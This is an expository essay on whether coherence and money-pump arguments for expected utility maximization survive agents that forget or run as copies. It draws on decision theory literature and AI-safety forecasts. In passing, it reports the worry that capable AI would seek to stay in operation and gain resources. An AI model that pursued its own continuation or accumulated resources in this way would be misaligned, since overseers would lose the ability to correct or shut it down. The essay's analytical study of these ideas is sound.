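# Do coherence arguments for expected utility maximization survive copying and forgetting?

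## What coherence arguments claim and what they assume about the agent

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and in much of philosophy. An agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coherence argument is an argument that an agent that does not choose this way will accept avoidable losses, and so has reason to change or comes under pressure to. Philosophers have mostly used such arguments to defend expected utility as a standard of rationality. Since the late 2000s, some writers on AI safety have used them to predict that very capable AI systems will avoid such losses and will therefore behave as expected utility maximizers.

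The usual coherence arguments concern a single agent that makes its choices one after another and knows what it has already done. Software often doesn't fit this description, because an operator can run thousands of copies of a program at once, clear its memory between tasks, or test it in a simulation that it cannot tell from a real situation. Some parts of the arguments depend on memory and on being in one place, and others may not, so each part has to be examined separately.

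### Expected utility and the four axioms

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. Expected utility uses the same recipe with two substitutions. Utilities, which measure how much the agent wants an outcome, take the place of sums of money, and the agent's own degrees of belief take the place of the coin's known chances. For an act a,

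EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. Take someone who thinks rain 80% likely and gives utility 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 7 to a walk with an umbrella and 0 to a soaking. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so this person should take it.

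The recipe takes the utilities as given. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover them from something more basic, the agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, a certain outcome included. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
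- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance is low enough.
- Independence: a preference between A and B stays as it was when each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third option. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

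If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent ranks lotteries exactly by their expected utility. Levine (2026) adds, in the survey *Math for AI Safety*, that this function is unique apart from the choice of its zero and its unit. Conversely, an agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function. The result doesn't require the agent to store utilities or calculate expected utilities. It describes only how the agent would choose, which Bales points out is enough for predicting behaviour.

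Of the four axioms, independence is the one people most famously violate. In a version of the Allais paradox, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m), and the second requires 0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m). Halving both sides of the first inequality gives 0.5 × U($1m) > 0.45 × U($5m), which contradicts the second.

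### Money pumps

Money pumps are meant to show why an agent should mind breaking an axiom. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept.

Suppose an agent prefers a clock to a lamp, a lamp to a rug, and a rug to a clock, in each case by a margin worth more than a dollar. It owns the clock. A dealer offers the rug in exchange for the clock and $1, and the agent accepts, since it likes the rug better. The dealer then offers the lamp for the rug and another $1, and the agent accepts again. The dealer then offers the clock for the lamp and another $1. The agent accepts and now has the clock it began with and $3 less. Its course of action was dominated, because refusing every offer would have been better in one respect it cares about and worse in none.

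The fullest recent treatment, Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), tells the same story about a dean who sells a new professor three job contracts in a circle at $20 a swap. Gustafsson does not find this simple version very convincing. Someone can lose money to a better-informed dealer without being irrational, so a fair test requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance. With that knowledge, the simple pump fails. Suppose that a refusal ends the dealing. The agent can see that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second means ending with the clock and $3 less, while refusing means keeping the rug and being $1 down. It prefers the rug, so it would refuse the second trade. The first trade then amounts to buying the rug for $1, which the agent is happy to do, and it stops there.

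The agent still loses money if the dealer rearranges the offers. The dealer first asks for $1 to go away and let the agent keep its clock. If the agent refuses, the dealer offers to trade the lamp for the clock at no charge. If the agent refuses that too, the dealer offers the rug for the clock, also free. The agent reasons backward. It would take the rug at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between the lamp and the rug, and it would take the lamp. The first offer is therefore a choice between the clock less $1 and the lamp. The agent prefers the clock even at that price, so it pays, although it knew from the start that refusing all three offers would let it keep the clock for free. Paying is sensible given how the agent would choose later, so Gustafsson blames the circular preferences rather than the decision to pay.

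The reasoning assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last. It also assumes that the agent judges each choice only by what can still happen, giving no weight to offers it has already refused. An agent that does give weight to refused offers can avoid some money pumps, but it has to remember those offers.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses the Allais preferences to show that an agent that violates independence can also be money-pumped. If the agent wins a coin toss, it gets either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, depending on whether a switch is set to A or B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the options amount to a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, and the agent prefers the second, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If it wins the toss, it prefers the certain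 million to the 90% chance, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A and is two cents poorer than if it had left the switch alone.

Similar reasoning applies to beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. It is offered a deal that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the deal at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and loses 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

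### From avoidable losses to a forecast about AI

The argument about AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximizer will, in some situations, pursue a dominated course of action.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated courses of action.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will behave as an expected utility maximizer.

People who accept the conclusion often worry about what an expected utility maximizer would do. Staying in operation and gaining resources help achieve a wide range of goals, and a capable system that tried to do these things could be dangerous.

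In an early version of the argument, *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) expected systems that can improve themselves to clarify their goals, write them down as utility functions, and bring their actions closer to the rational behaviour of economic theory. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, repeats his example of a traveller who spends a lot on taxis because their preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland run in a circle.

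Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the argument its best-known form, which does not assume that the agent can modify itself. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he claims that if humans cannot catch a very capable machine going in circles or throwing away things it wants, they have no better model of it than one with probabilities and a utility function. He cites a large family of "coherence theorems" in support, but concedes in a footnote that nothing he walks through is strictly such a theorem. For the real argument, he points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result in statistics about which decision rules are not dominated.

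People still make this argument. Levine calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result the classical coherence theorem and asks why anyone should expect agents to satisfy its axioms. Part of his answer is that an agent with circular preferences becomes poorer by trading, so competition may over time favour agents that fit the model, even if nobody designed them to. He adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward and so explicitly builds in an objective.

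### Objections that do not depend on memory

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms with a utility function but does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments can establish the premise only with further assumptions about how the agent chooses, and those assumptions may be false of AI.

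Much of this dispute is about completeness. Consider someone who has no preference between a job in Lisbon and one in Oslo, and still has none when the Lisbon employer adds $100 to the salary. Someone indifferent between the two would now take Lisbon, so this person instead has a gap in their preferences, which completeness forbids. The gap makes a loss possible, since they might swap the better Lisbon offer for Oslo and later swap Oslo for the original Lisbon offer. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. They can decline any offer worse than one they have already given up, provided they remember it. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness still works if the aim is only to model how a system behaves, but he leaves the question open.

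His own objection to the first premise is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest candidate involves an agent that will accept no risk of some terrible outcome, so it would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. This may be strange, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets some protection for its money. Independence is also disputed. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can violate this axiom without becoming exploitable, and that the most reflectively stable agents, roughly those that would not want to rewrite themselves, may turn out to be the ones that violate it.

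Bales also doubts the second premise, on practical grounds. Company boards operate under heavy competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. With three directors, one majority can favour X over Y, another Y over Z, and a third Z over X. Firms evidently tolerate this. An exploiter would have to know about the circle, want to use it and have the right goods to trade, and someone set on taking advantage of an AI system could just as easily lie to it. Full coherence also takes effort that developers could spend elsewhere, and the calculation becomes intractable when the system's picture of the world is detailed enough. Bales accepts the weaker claim that selection and design will push AI systems toward approximating an agent that cannot be money-pumped, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a real threat. The strength of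 this tendency will vary with the system and its surroundings.

The remaining objection is that the conclusion, even if correct, may not restrict how an agent behaves. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah observed that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to doing exactly what the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The agent maximizes this function perfectly, whether it runs a company or only twitches. Bales makes the point with a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get the apple back. If the trader wanted first a banana, then a carrot, then an apple, none of these trades was a mistake.

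Money-pump arguments therefore need a limit on how finely one may describe outcomes. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only when it would be rational to care about the difference. That may be enough for a theory of rationality, but forecasting a machine's behaviour requires knowing which outcomes the machine in fact treats as different, and the axioms don't specify this.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the objection proves less than people assume. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out other behaviour. She also argues that an observer's ability to invent a utility function for an agent does not make the agent coherent, because the agent has internal workings too. She imagines an assistant program that takes a gym membership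 for its user at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. An outsider could say that the program wanted this exact sequence. But suppose it actually has three simpler preferences, for membership, for better membership and for the user's money, and weighs them differently at each step. Then it is paying $6 for less than it had at $5, and by its own standards it has reason to change.

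Grace describes three ways such pressure could act. The agent may reform itself, its makers or their training procedure may reform it, or more coherent rivals may beat it. She expects the reformed agent to resemble the old one but waste less, and so to push harder toward whatever it was already pushing toward. She also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans are still incoherent on the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of it. A companion page from AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, adds that the arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices could thwart.

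Grace's reply preserves a version of the argument in which the pressure toward coherence is a matter of degree. The strength of that pressure depends on how often a system's choices actually combine into losses, and on whether anything inside or outside the system detects those losses. Both may change when the system forgets or runs in many copies.

### Decision trees, forgetting and copies

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. The tree starts at a root and branches at each decision point, with one branch for every available action, and at each chance event, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a leaf with a utility. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, use this model for a single agent that may forget. The model represents forgetting with information sets, which are groups of decision points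 that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set. It cannot prescribe different things at two points in the same set, because the agent would not know which instruction applied.

Here is a small tree in words. In the morning an agent puts a key in the left or the right drawer. In the evening it opens one drawer and gets 10 if the key is inside and 0 if not. The tree has one decision point in the morning, two in the evening (key on the left, key on the right) and four leaves. If the agent remembers the morning, each evening point is an information set by itself, and the agent gets 10 whichever drawer it used. If it forgets, the two evening points form one information set. Let p be the probability that it puts the key on the left and q the probability that it looks there. Its expected utility is

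10pq + 10(1 − p)(1 − q).

Using the same drawer both times, left or right, gives 10. Tossing a coin each time gives 5 on average. The forgetful agent can do as well as the one that remembers, but only if it follows a plan that coordinates its morning and evening actions.

An agent has perfect recall if, at every decision point, it still has all the information it had before and knows what it has done. Otherwise it has imperfect recall, as in the evening case. Imperfect recall differs from ordinary ignorance. If a stranger had put the key in one of the drawers at random, the agent would be just as uncertain in the evening, but it would have forgotten nothing. A more extreme condition, absentmindedness, arises when an agent can pass through the same information set more than once without knowing it. The standard example is a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

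An agent's memory also affects whether it needs to randomize. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a lone agent with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomizing, even if it can observe little of the world, but an agent with imperfect recall may need to. Their example is a recommendation system that runs on many phones, which cannot contact one another for a day. The designers want to learn which content works. If the phones followed a fixed rule, they would all show the same content and the designers would learn very little, so each phone should pick at random.

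The phones are copies, and they fit the model because the tree does not specify who acts at each decision point. In 1957 the mathematician John Isbell interpreted the single player of such a game as an organization of many agents with one interest. The key problem then need not involve forgetting in the everyday sense. One employee puts the key away, another looks for it, they cannot speak, and the firm gets the 10. The tree, the information sets and the formula are the same as before. The employees could also be two copies of one program, running in two buildings. They could even act at the same moment, because the information set ensures that the move placed lower in the tree cannot depend on the one above it. The second copy never had the first copy's information, so it has not forgotten anything. The model still counts this as imperfect recall, because information that the player had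 at one decision point is missing at another.

Tewolde and colleagues list several ways in which AI systems come to be in this position:

- Designers may make a system forget for the sake of privacy. A driving assistant that takes over after a serious human error needs to judge how good the driver is, and yet may not store information about that person.
- A system may be spread over many nodes that do not all have the same information.
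- Users may run the same source code in many separate contexts, and it can be useful to treat all the running instances as one agent.
- Another party may simulate the system to check that it will act in a trustworthy way, in which case the real instance will generally not know what the simulated one knew.

A single forgetful player can represent several copies only if they all care about the same result, because each leaf of the tree carries one utility for the whole player. The employees meet this condition, since they all care about the firm's payoff of 10. If each copy wants the money for itself, a leaf needs a separate utility for each copy, and the copies are separate players.

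### The assumptions to test

The money pumps and the argument built on them take four things for granted about the agent:

1. It remembers. At each offer it knows which offers came before and how it answered them, so it can tell where in the tree it is.
2. It acts at one place at a time. One agent holds the clock, then the rug, then the lamp, and no copy of it is answering the same dealer somewhere else.
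3. Its goal is the same at every decision point. The agent that pays for the lamp and the agent that pays for the clock want the same things and draw on the same purse.
4. It can be offered trades in sequence. A dealer, or the mere run of events, can bring it the second choice after the first and let the losses add up.

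## Money pumps and what the agent has to remember

Forgetting strengthens several money-pump arguments, even though an agent that has lost track of its trades has an excuse for losing money. In the best-known ways of escaping a money pump, the agent uses memory to stick to an earlier plan or to refuse an offer because of something it has already given up. An agent that can do neither may lose money through preferences that would otherwise have been harmless.

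### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described people who make a plan and later no longer want to follow it. Suppose someone would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 would rather take the $100 than wait a day for $110. If they don't foresee the change, they plan to wait but then take the $100. If they do foresee it, Strotz thought, they can either bind themselves in advance or pick the best plan that they will actually carry out. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended another option, carrying out the original plan because they adopted it. Decision theorists now call these approaches naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. The labels also apply to agents whose preferences never change, such as the one that prefers a clock to a lamp, a lamp to a rug, and a rug to a clock.

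A naive chooser picks a plan from all those still open to it and takes the first step, without asking whether it will later take the rest. With circular preferences no plan is best, because for any result the agent likes some other result more. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore gives the naive agent a weaker test, which here rules out only paying for something that is available for free. In the simple pump, the agent can trade a clock for a rug, trade the rug for a lamp, and then pay a fee to trade the lamp back for the clock. The naive agent may plan to stop at the lamp, so it accepts the first two trades. Once it holds the lamp, it can no longer keep the clock for free, and it would rather pay the fee and have the clock than keep the lamp, so it pays. The agent has to know what it holds and which offers may still come, but it doesn't need to know anything about the past.

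A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do at later offers and treats those predictions as fixed. This backward reasoning defeats the simple pump, but it also leads the agent to pay when the dealer rearranges the offers and asks for $1 to go away. *Money Pump with Foresight* attributes the success of one such pump to the would-be exploiter's persistence. A sophisticated agent needs no record of its own choices, but it does need to know how far the dealing has gone, because that determines which offers are still to come.

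An agent's past choices can still undermine backward reasoning. Some pumps rely on predictions about what the agent would do after a choice it had no good reason to make. Having made such a choice, the agent might stop trusting its own judgment, and then the predictions fail. Gustafsson avoids this problem by designing pumps in which the choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading immediately. Forgetting would sometimes remove the problem too, because an agent that can't remember its mistake, or infer it from its surroundings, will choose as if it had never made one.

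A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would otherwise prefer to do something else. It plans to refuse all of the rearranged offers, so it keeps the clock without paying anything. The last offer is the hard one, because the agent prefers the rug to the clock it holds but refuses because of its plan.

Suppose the agent forgets everything, including its plan, just before the last offer. It has a clock and prefers rugs to clocks, so when the dealer offers an even swap, it accepts. Foreseeing the memory loss does not help, because the agent then knows it will take the rug at the last offer, and so it pays the dealer to go away, as a sophisticated agent does.

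### Ignoring the past and having no access to it

Gustafsson's money pumps rely on the assumption that resolute choice is not a rational option. This assumption is part of a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that this rules out the obvious defence, which is to look at the whole tree, choose an ending in which one has not lost money, and stick to it. One reply was that the memoryless setting is just a toy problem that illustrates the key issues.

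An agent could satisfy the principle while remembering every offer, if it considered them all irrelevant. Gustafsson defends the principle by rejecting six accounts of how resolute choice might work. In the simplest, the agent acts against its own preference. He thinks this is irrational, since the preference is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. The agent adopted the plan to get something it wanted, and by the last offer it can get something it wants more by abandoning the plan. In another account, the agent cares about keeping to its plans for their own sake. He replies that whatever reasons it had for adopting the plan have lapsed, and that a missed chance to keep the clock for free is a sunk cost.

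These objections are about what is rational. A developer could still build a system that follows its plans regardless, and that system would keep the clock. So someone using money pumps to forecast what AI will do can't just assume separability. But an agent with no access to the past can't let the past affect its choices, whichever theory of rationality is right. For such an agent, separability, the most disputed assumption of the money-pump arguments, is nearly a description of how it chooses. The match is not exact because separability also presupposes that the agent knows what lies ahead, and forgetting can remove that knowledge too.

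### A gap in preferences and a rule that looks back

Few people defend circular preferences, but more defend incomplete ones, and their usual defence depends on memory. In the earlier job example, A is the Lisbon post with the extra $100, A− is the same post without it, and B is the Oslo post. The agent prefers A to A− and has no preference between B and either of them, so it may swap A for B and then B for A−.

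Thornley's rule blocks the second swap: the agent never chooses anything that it likes less than an option it has turned down.

If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule never makes it act against a preference. Suppose the agent gives up A knowing that it will next choose between X and Y. It would do so only if at least one of them is no worse than A. Now suppose the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. If the agent preferred X to Y, then by transitivity Y would also be worse than A, and the agent would have kept A.

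Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. Petersen's agent may follow any plan that is acceptable when it chooses, except one that was strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. This protects it from both losses that its preferences would force on it and losses that they would only permit. The result holds for naive and sophisticated choosers, with and without uncertainty, although for naive choosers the probabilities of events must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For agents that discover new offers on the way, the rule is never to pick something if they knew that they could have had something better before. In all these versions, the agent consults a record of its earlier options. The record can be short. An agent that has given up both A and A− needs to remember only A, since anything worse than A− is also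 worse than A.

Gustafsson tries to show that incomplete preferences lead to losses anyway. Suppose the agent has the Lisbon job with a $300 bonus, and that a few hundred dollars either way would not settle its choice between Lisbon and Oslo. It knows that the dealer will make four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Keep Lisbon, but give up $100 of the bonus.
2. Keep Lisbon, but give up $200 of the bonus.
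3. Take Oslo.
4. Take Oslo and pay $100.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps Lisbon and the full $300. In Gustafsson's argument, it reasons backward from the last offer with some caution. At offer 4, it might accept or refuse. At offer 3, it therefore takes Oslo, because refusing might leave it with Oslo less $100 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to Oslo. At offer 2, it has no preference between Lisbon with $100 and the Oslo job it would otherwise take, so again it might accept or refuse. At offer 1, refusing might leave it with only $100 of the bonus and cannot lead to anything it prefers to Lisbon with $200. It therefore accepts offer 1 and gives up $100.

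An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids this. It will not take Oslo less $100 at offer 4 after turning down Oslo at offer 3, so it can keep Lisbon with the full bonus and has no reason to pay at the start. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to keep to one's plan, unless one prefers to depart from it, would block his argument, but he doesn't see what would be irrational about departing, given that the better Oslo offer is gone. An agent that has forgotten the better Oslo offer can't apply Thornley's rule, whether or not rationality requires it. If the agent still knows which offers remain, Gustafsson's pump works on it.

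### What an agent without a record can safely accept

If the agent's memory is erased between the two swaps, it holds B when someone offers it A−, but it can't tell whether it gave up A to get B or owned B from the beginning. It therefore has to respond the same way in both cases. The result below is an inference from the definitions, and Thornley, Petersen and Gustafsson do not state it.

Suppose there are finitely many things to hold, and the agent's rule reads only the present holding and the present offer. Suppose also that it accepts every strict improvement and that trades can arrive in any order. Count it as a loss if a finite series of accepted trades takes the agent from some X to something it likes less than X. The agent is then safe from losses if and only if there is a complete ranking of the options, with ties allowed, such that

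- no trade the agent accepts moves it down the ranking, and
- whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option ranks strictly higher.

Such a ranking is enough. If no single trade moves the agent down the ranking, no series of trades does, so the agent cannot end up with something it likes less than what it had.

We can show that safety requires a ranking by sorting the options into groups. X leads to Y if some series of accepted trades takes the agent from X to Y, and two options are in the same group if each leads to the other. Different groups cannot lead around in a circle, because they would then be a single group. So we can order the groups so that every accepted trade either stays inside a group or moves to a higher one. If the agent prefers Y to X, it accepts Y in exchange for X, so Y is not in a lower group. Y cannot be in the same group either, because accepted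 trades would then take the agent from Y back to X, at a loss. So Y is in a higher group, and the order of the groups is the ranking.

Petersen cites a known result of Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that a preference relation extends to a complete and transitive one exactly when it has no cycle containing a strict preference. The inference applies the same condition to the trades that an agent without a record accepts.

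In the example, the agent can safely accept B for A or A− for B, but not both. If it accepts B for A, it has to treat B as at least as good as A, and if it accepts A− for B, it has to treat B as no better than A−. An agent that chooses at random has the same problem, as long as it accepts each trade with positive probability. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* uses a behavioural definition on which an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. An agent that did this with even odds and kept no record would go from A to B to A− a quarter of the time.

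It can also refuse both trades. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, describe a committee that does this. Two people share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. One ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. The other ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. The committee never ends up with a topping that both members like less than an earlier one, and it needs no record of past trades. Wentworth had earlier used such committees to argue that a system can avoid exploitation without a utility function.

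He and Lorell now think that this safety makes the committee miss gains. If it has mushroom, one member vetoes a change to anchovy. If it has anchovy, the other vetoes a change to pepperoni. Yet both would happily go from mushroom to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which each gives up one veto with a certain probability. If they choose the two probabilities so that they expect to have anchovy as often as before, the only overall effect is less mushroom and more pepperoni. When both give up their vetoes, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which completes its preferences over the three. The argument is informal. It assumes that the members expect the same offers, and in its simplest version they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

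In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen disputes that avoiding losses amounts to completing one's preferences. The agent starts with several acceptable plans and picks one arbitrarily, so its later behaviour does not reveal a preference it had all along. A commenter replied that after the choice the agent still acts as if its preferences were complete. But an agent with a record of what it held earlier can at least choose differently between B and A− on different occasions. It keeps B after giving up A, but can take A− if it started with B. Without that record, it has to treat both cases the same way.

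The inference doesn't hold if the dealer never offers A− after B, because accepting both trades then does no harm. It also doesn't cover infinite series of trades. Gustafsson describes a dealer who gives the agent a little more money at every trade but takes back everything, plus a fee, if the agent never stops. An agent that accepts every improvement loses money, even though its only preference is for more money.

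Most importantly, the ranking does not have to satisfy independence. An agent with Allais preferences can rank a certain $1 million first, a 90% chance of $5 million second, a 45% chance of $5 million third and a 50% chance of $1 million last. It can trade upward through this list without ever losing by its own standards. A money pump argument for independence needs a chance event between one choice and the next.

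### The mother and the coin

The best-known example comes from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This violates independence, which implies that if she is indifferent between the two children getting the treat, a half chance of each is just as good as either.

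The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. Machina expects her to answer that Benjamin has had his chance.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, give a general version of Machina's reply, in which the agent's later preferences come from its original ones and take into account any risk it has already borne. For example, if the mother gives Abigail the treat when Abigail wins the toss, her procedure gives each child a 50% chance. If she tosses again whenever Abigail wins, Abigail's overall chance is 25% and Benjamin's is 75%. The mother wanted an even chance, so the second toss looks worse to her. But she can reason like this only if she knows that she has already tossed the coin.

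In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond had argued for the opposite view, which he called consequentialism. He held that only the consequences an agent can still reach should matter at any point in a decision tree, so two trees that offer the same consequences should lead to the same choice. Suppose a coin toss gives the Allais agent nothing on tails and a choice on heads. If it chooses after the coin has landed heads, it picks a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, since tails is now irrelevant. Before the toss, that choice amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million. So an agent choosing before the toss should also pick the 50% chance of $1 million over a 45% chance of $5 million. Most people with Allais preferences do the reverse. Applied to every possible tree, this reasoning yields independence.

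Gustafsson's pump for independence resembles Yudkowsky's switch but works even on an agent that looks ahead. The agent has a ticket that gives it a 90% chance of $5 million if a coin lands heads. It foresees that after heads it will accept a dealer's offer to swap the ticket for a guaranteed $1 million, so it pays a penny before the toss to prevent the offer. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the offer after heads.

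Gul and Lantto, in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), report Machina's answer to such arguments and find it compelling. The arguments assume consequentialism, which applies over time the same separability between branches that people like the mother reject. An agent that takes into account the risk it bore of tails can refuse the $1 million after heads and keep its ticket. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers a related defence: if the agent values a prospect such as an even chance in its own right, its behaviour over time does not show that it is irrational.

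These replies have some force as arguments about rationality. Hammond's premise is close to his conclusion, and someone who doubts independence has little reason to accept that premise. But the replies are much less help to a mother who forgets. If she forgets the toss before she hands over the treat, she sees the same treat, two children and coin as before, and she tosses again. She behaves as Hammond says she should, because she can base her choice only on what could still happen.

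The result is still fair when she forgets, because each child has an even chance of winning the toss she acts on, however many times she tosses. But she has to pay for the extra tosses. If each toss costs a penny and she forgets it with probability f before acting on it, she tosses 1/(1 − f) times on average, which is ten times when f is 0.9. If she always forgets, she never hands over the treat.

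Describing the outcomes more finely can restore independence. The mother could distinguish "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" from "Abigail gets the treat for no reason" and prefer the former. Her preferences are then consistent with expected utility, and she has no reason to toss twice. But she still has to remember the toss, because otherwise she can't tell which of the two outcomes she is about to bring about.

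Memory is necessary here, but it may not be enough. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues ran an experiment on fairness under uncertainty. Before the draw, subjects most commonly chose the option with fair chances, and after it they most commonly switched to the one with fair results. They may have switched because they judged only by consequences and were inconsistent over time. If so, remembering the draw would not have made them stand by it.

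An agent that forgets can also be safe without satisfying independence. Dekel and colleagues discuss agents that do not multiply probabilities across stages. Such an agent works backward from the end, replaces each later lottery with the sum of money it considers equally good, and then evaluates the earlier stage. It can violate expected utility within a single stage and still be consistent over time, and it never has to take past risks into account. However, it may care whether a coin is tossed in one stage or two, even when the final chances are the same. A mother who evaluated lotteries this way would also be indifferent to a toss that she has to act on afterwards, since both results are equally good to her, so she would no longer have the preference that the story is about.

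### Forgetting what happened and forgetting the plan

A natural reply is that the agent doesn't need memory if it fixes a plan at the start and follows it whatever happens. This is a form of resolute choice, and writers on AI alignment discuss an informal version of it as updateless choice. Whether the reply works depends on what the agent forgets. It can forget events, such as which offers came, what it gave up and how a coin landed. This happens to a program when its operator clears its history but leaves its instructions in place. The agent can also forget the plan, as when the operator deletes the program's instructions but keeps a full log of its trades.

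| Case | Keeps the plan, forgets events | Keeps events, forgets the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, lamp and rug | Keeps the clock, because "refuse everything" is the right instruction at every offer | Takes the rug at the last offer, unless it works out the plan again and follows it |
| Lisbon and Oslo | Is safe if the plan ranks the jobs or says to accept only strict improvements | Is safe if it still applies Thornley's rule to what it gave up |
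| Mother and coin | Tosses again, because "toss, then hand over the treat" begins with a toss | Hands over the treat, provided she knows which side stood for which child |

An agent can use a plan instead of remembering events only when the plan prescribes the same action at all points the agent cannot tell apart. "Refuse everything" meets this condition. "Toss once, then hand over the treat" fails it if the room looks the same before and after the toss, as does a plan to accept one of two identical-looking offers and refuse the other. Without a record, the agent can at best accept each offer with some probability q, so it accepts exactly one with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most a half.

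Changing the situation may help. The mother could write the result on her hand, or use a machine that drops the treat at random into one of two bowls. The machine combines the toss and the handover in a single act, leaving no time to forget between them, so she needs neither a record nor a preference that satisfies independence.

Forgetting the plan does less damage when the agent can reconstruct it. If one plan is clearly best, and the agent still has its original preferences and knows the original tree, it can repeat the calculation and reach the same plan. If several plans were equally acceptable, repeating the calculation won't tell the agent which one it chose. The person who put a key in one of two drawers has this problem, since "left both times" and "right both times" are equally good. Remembering either the plan or the event would be enough to find the key. Incomplete preferences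 produce many such cases because they leave more than one plan acceptable.

The agent can also store a plan outside its memory. In one of the accounts of resolute choice that Gustafsson rejects, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it later wants to follow it. In another, the agent makes itself unable to depart from the plan. Both changes could last even if the agent forgot everything that had happened. Gustafsson replies that the decision trees in his pumps do not include these options, and that a dealer could make them costly if they were included. He adds that an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid losses has not vindicated its original preferences.

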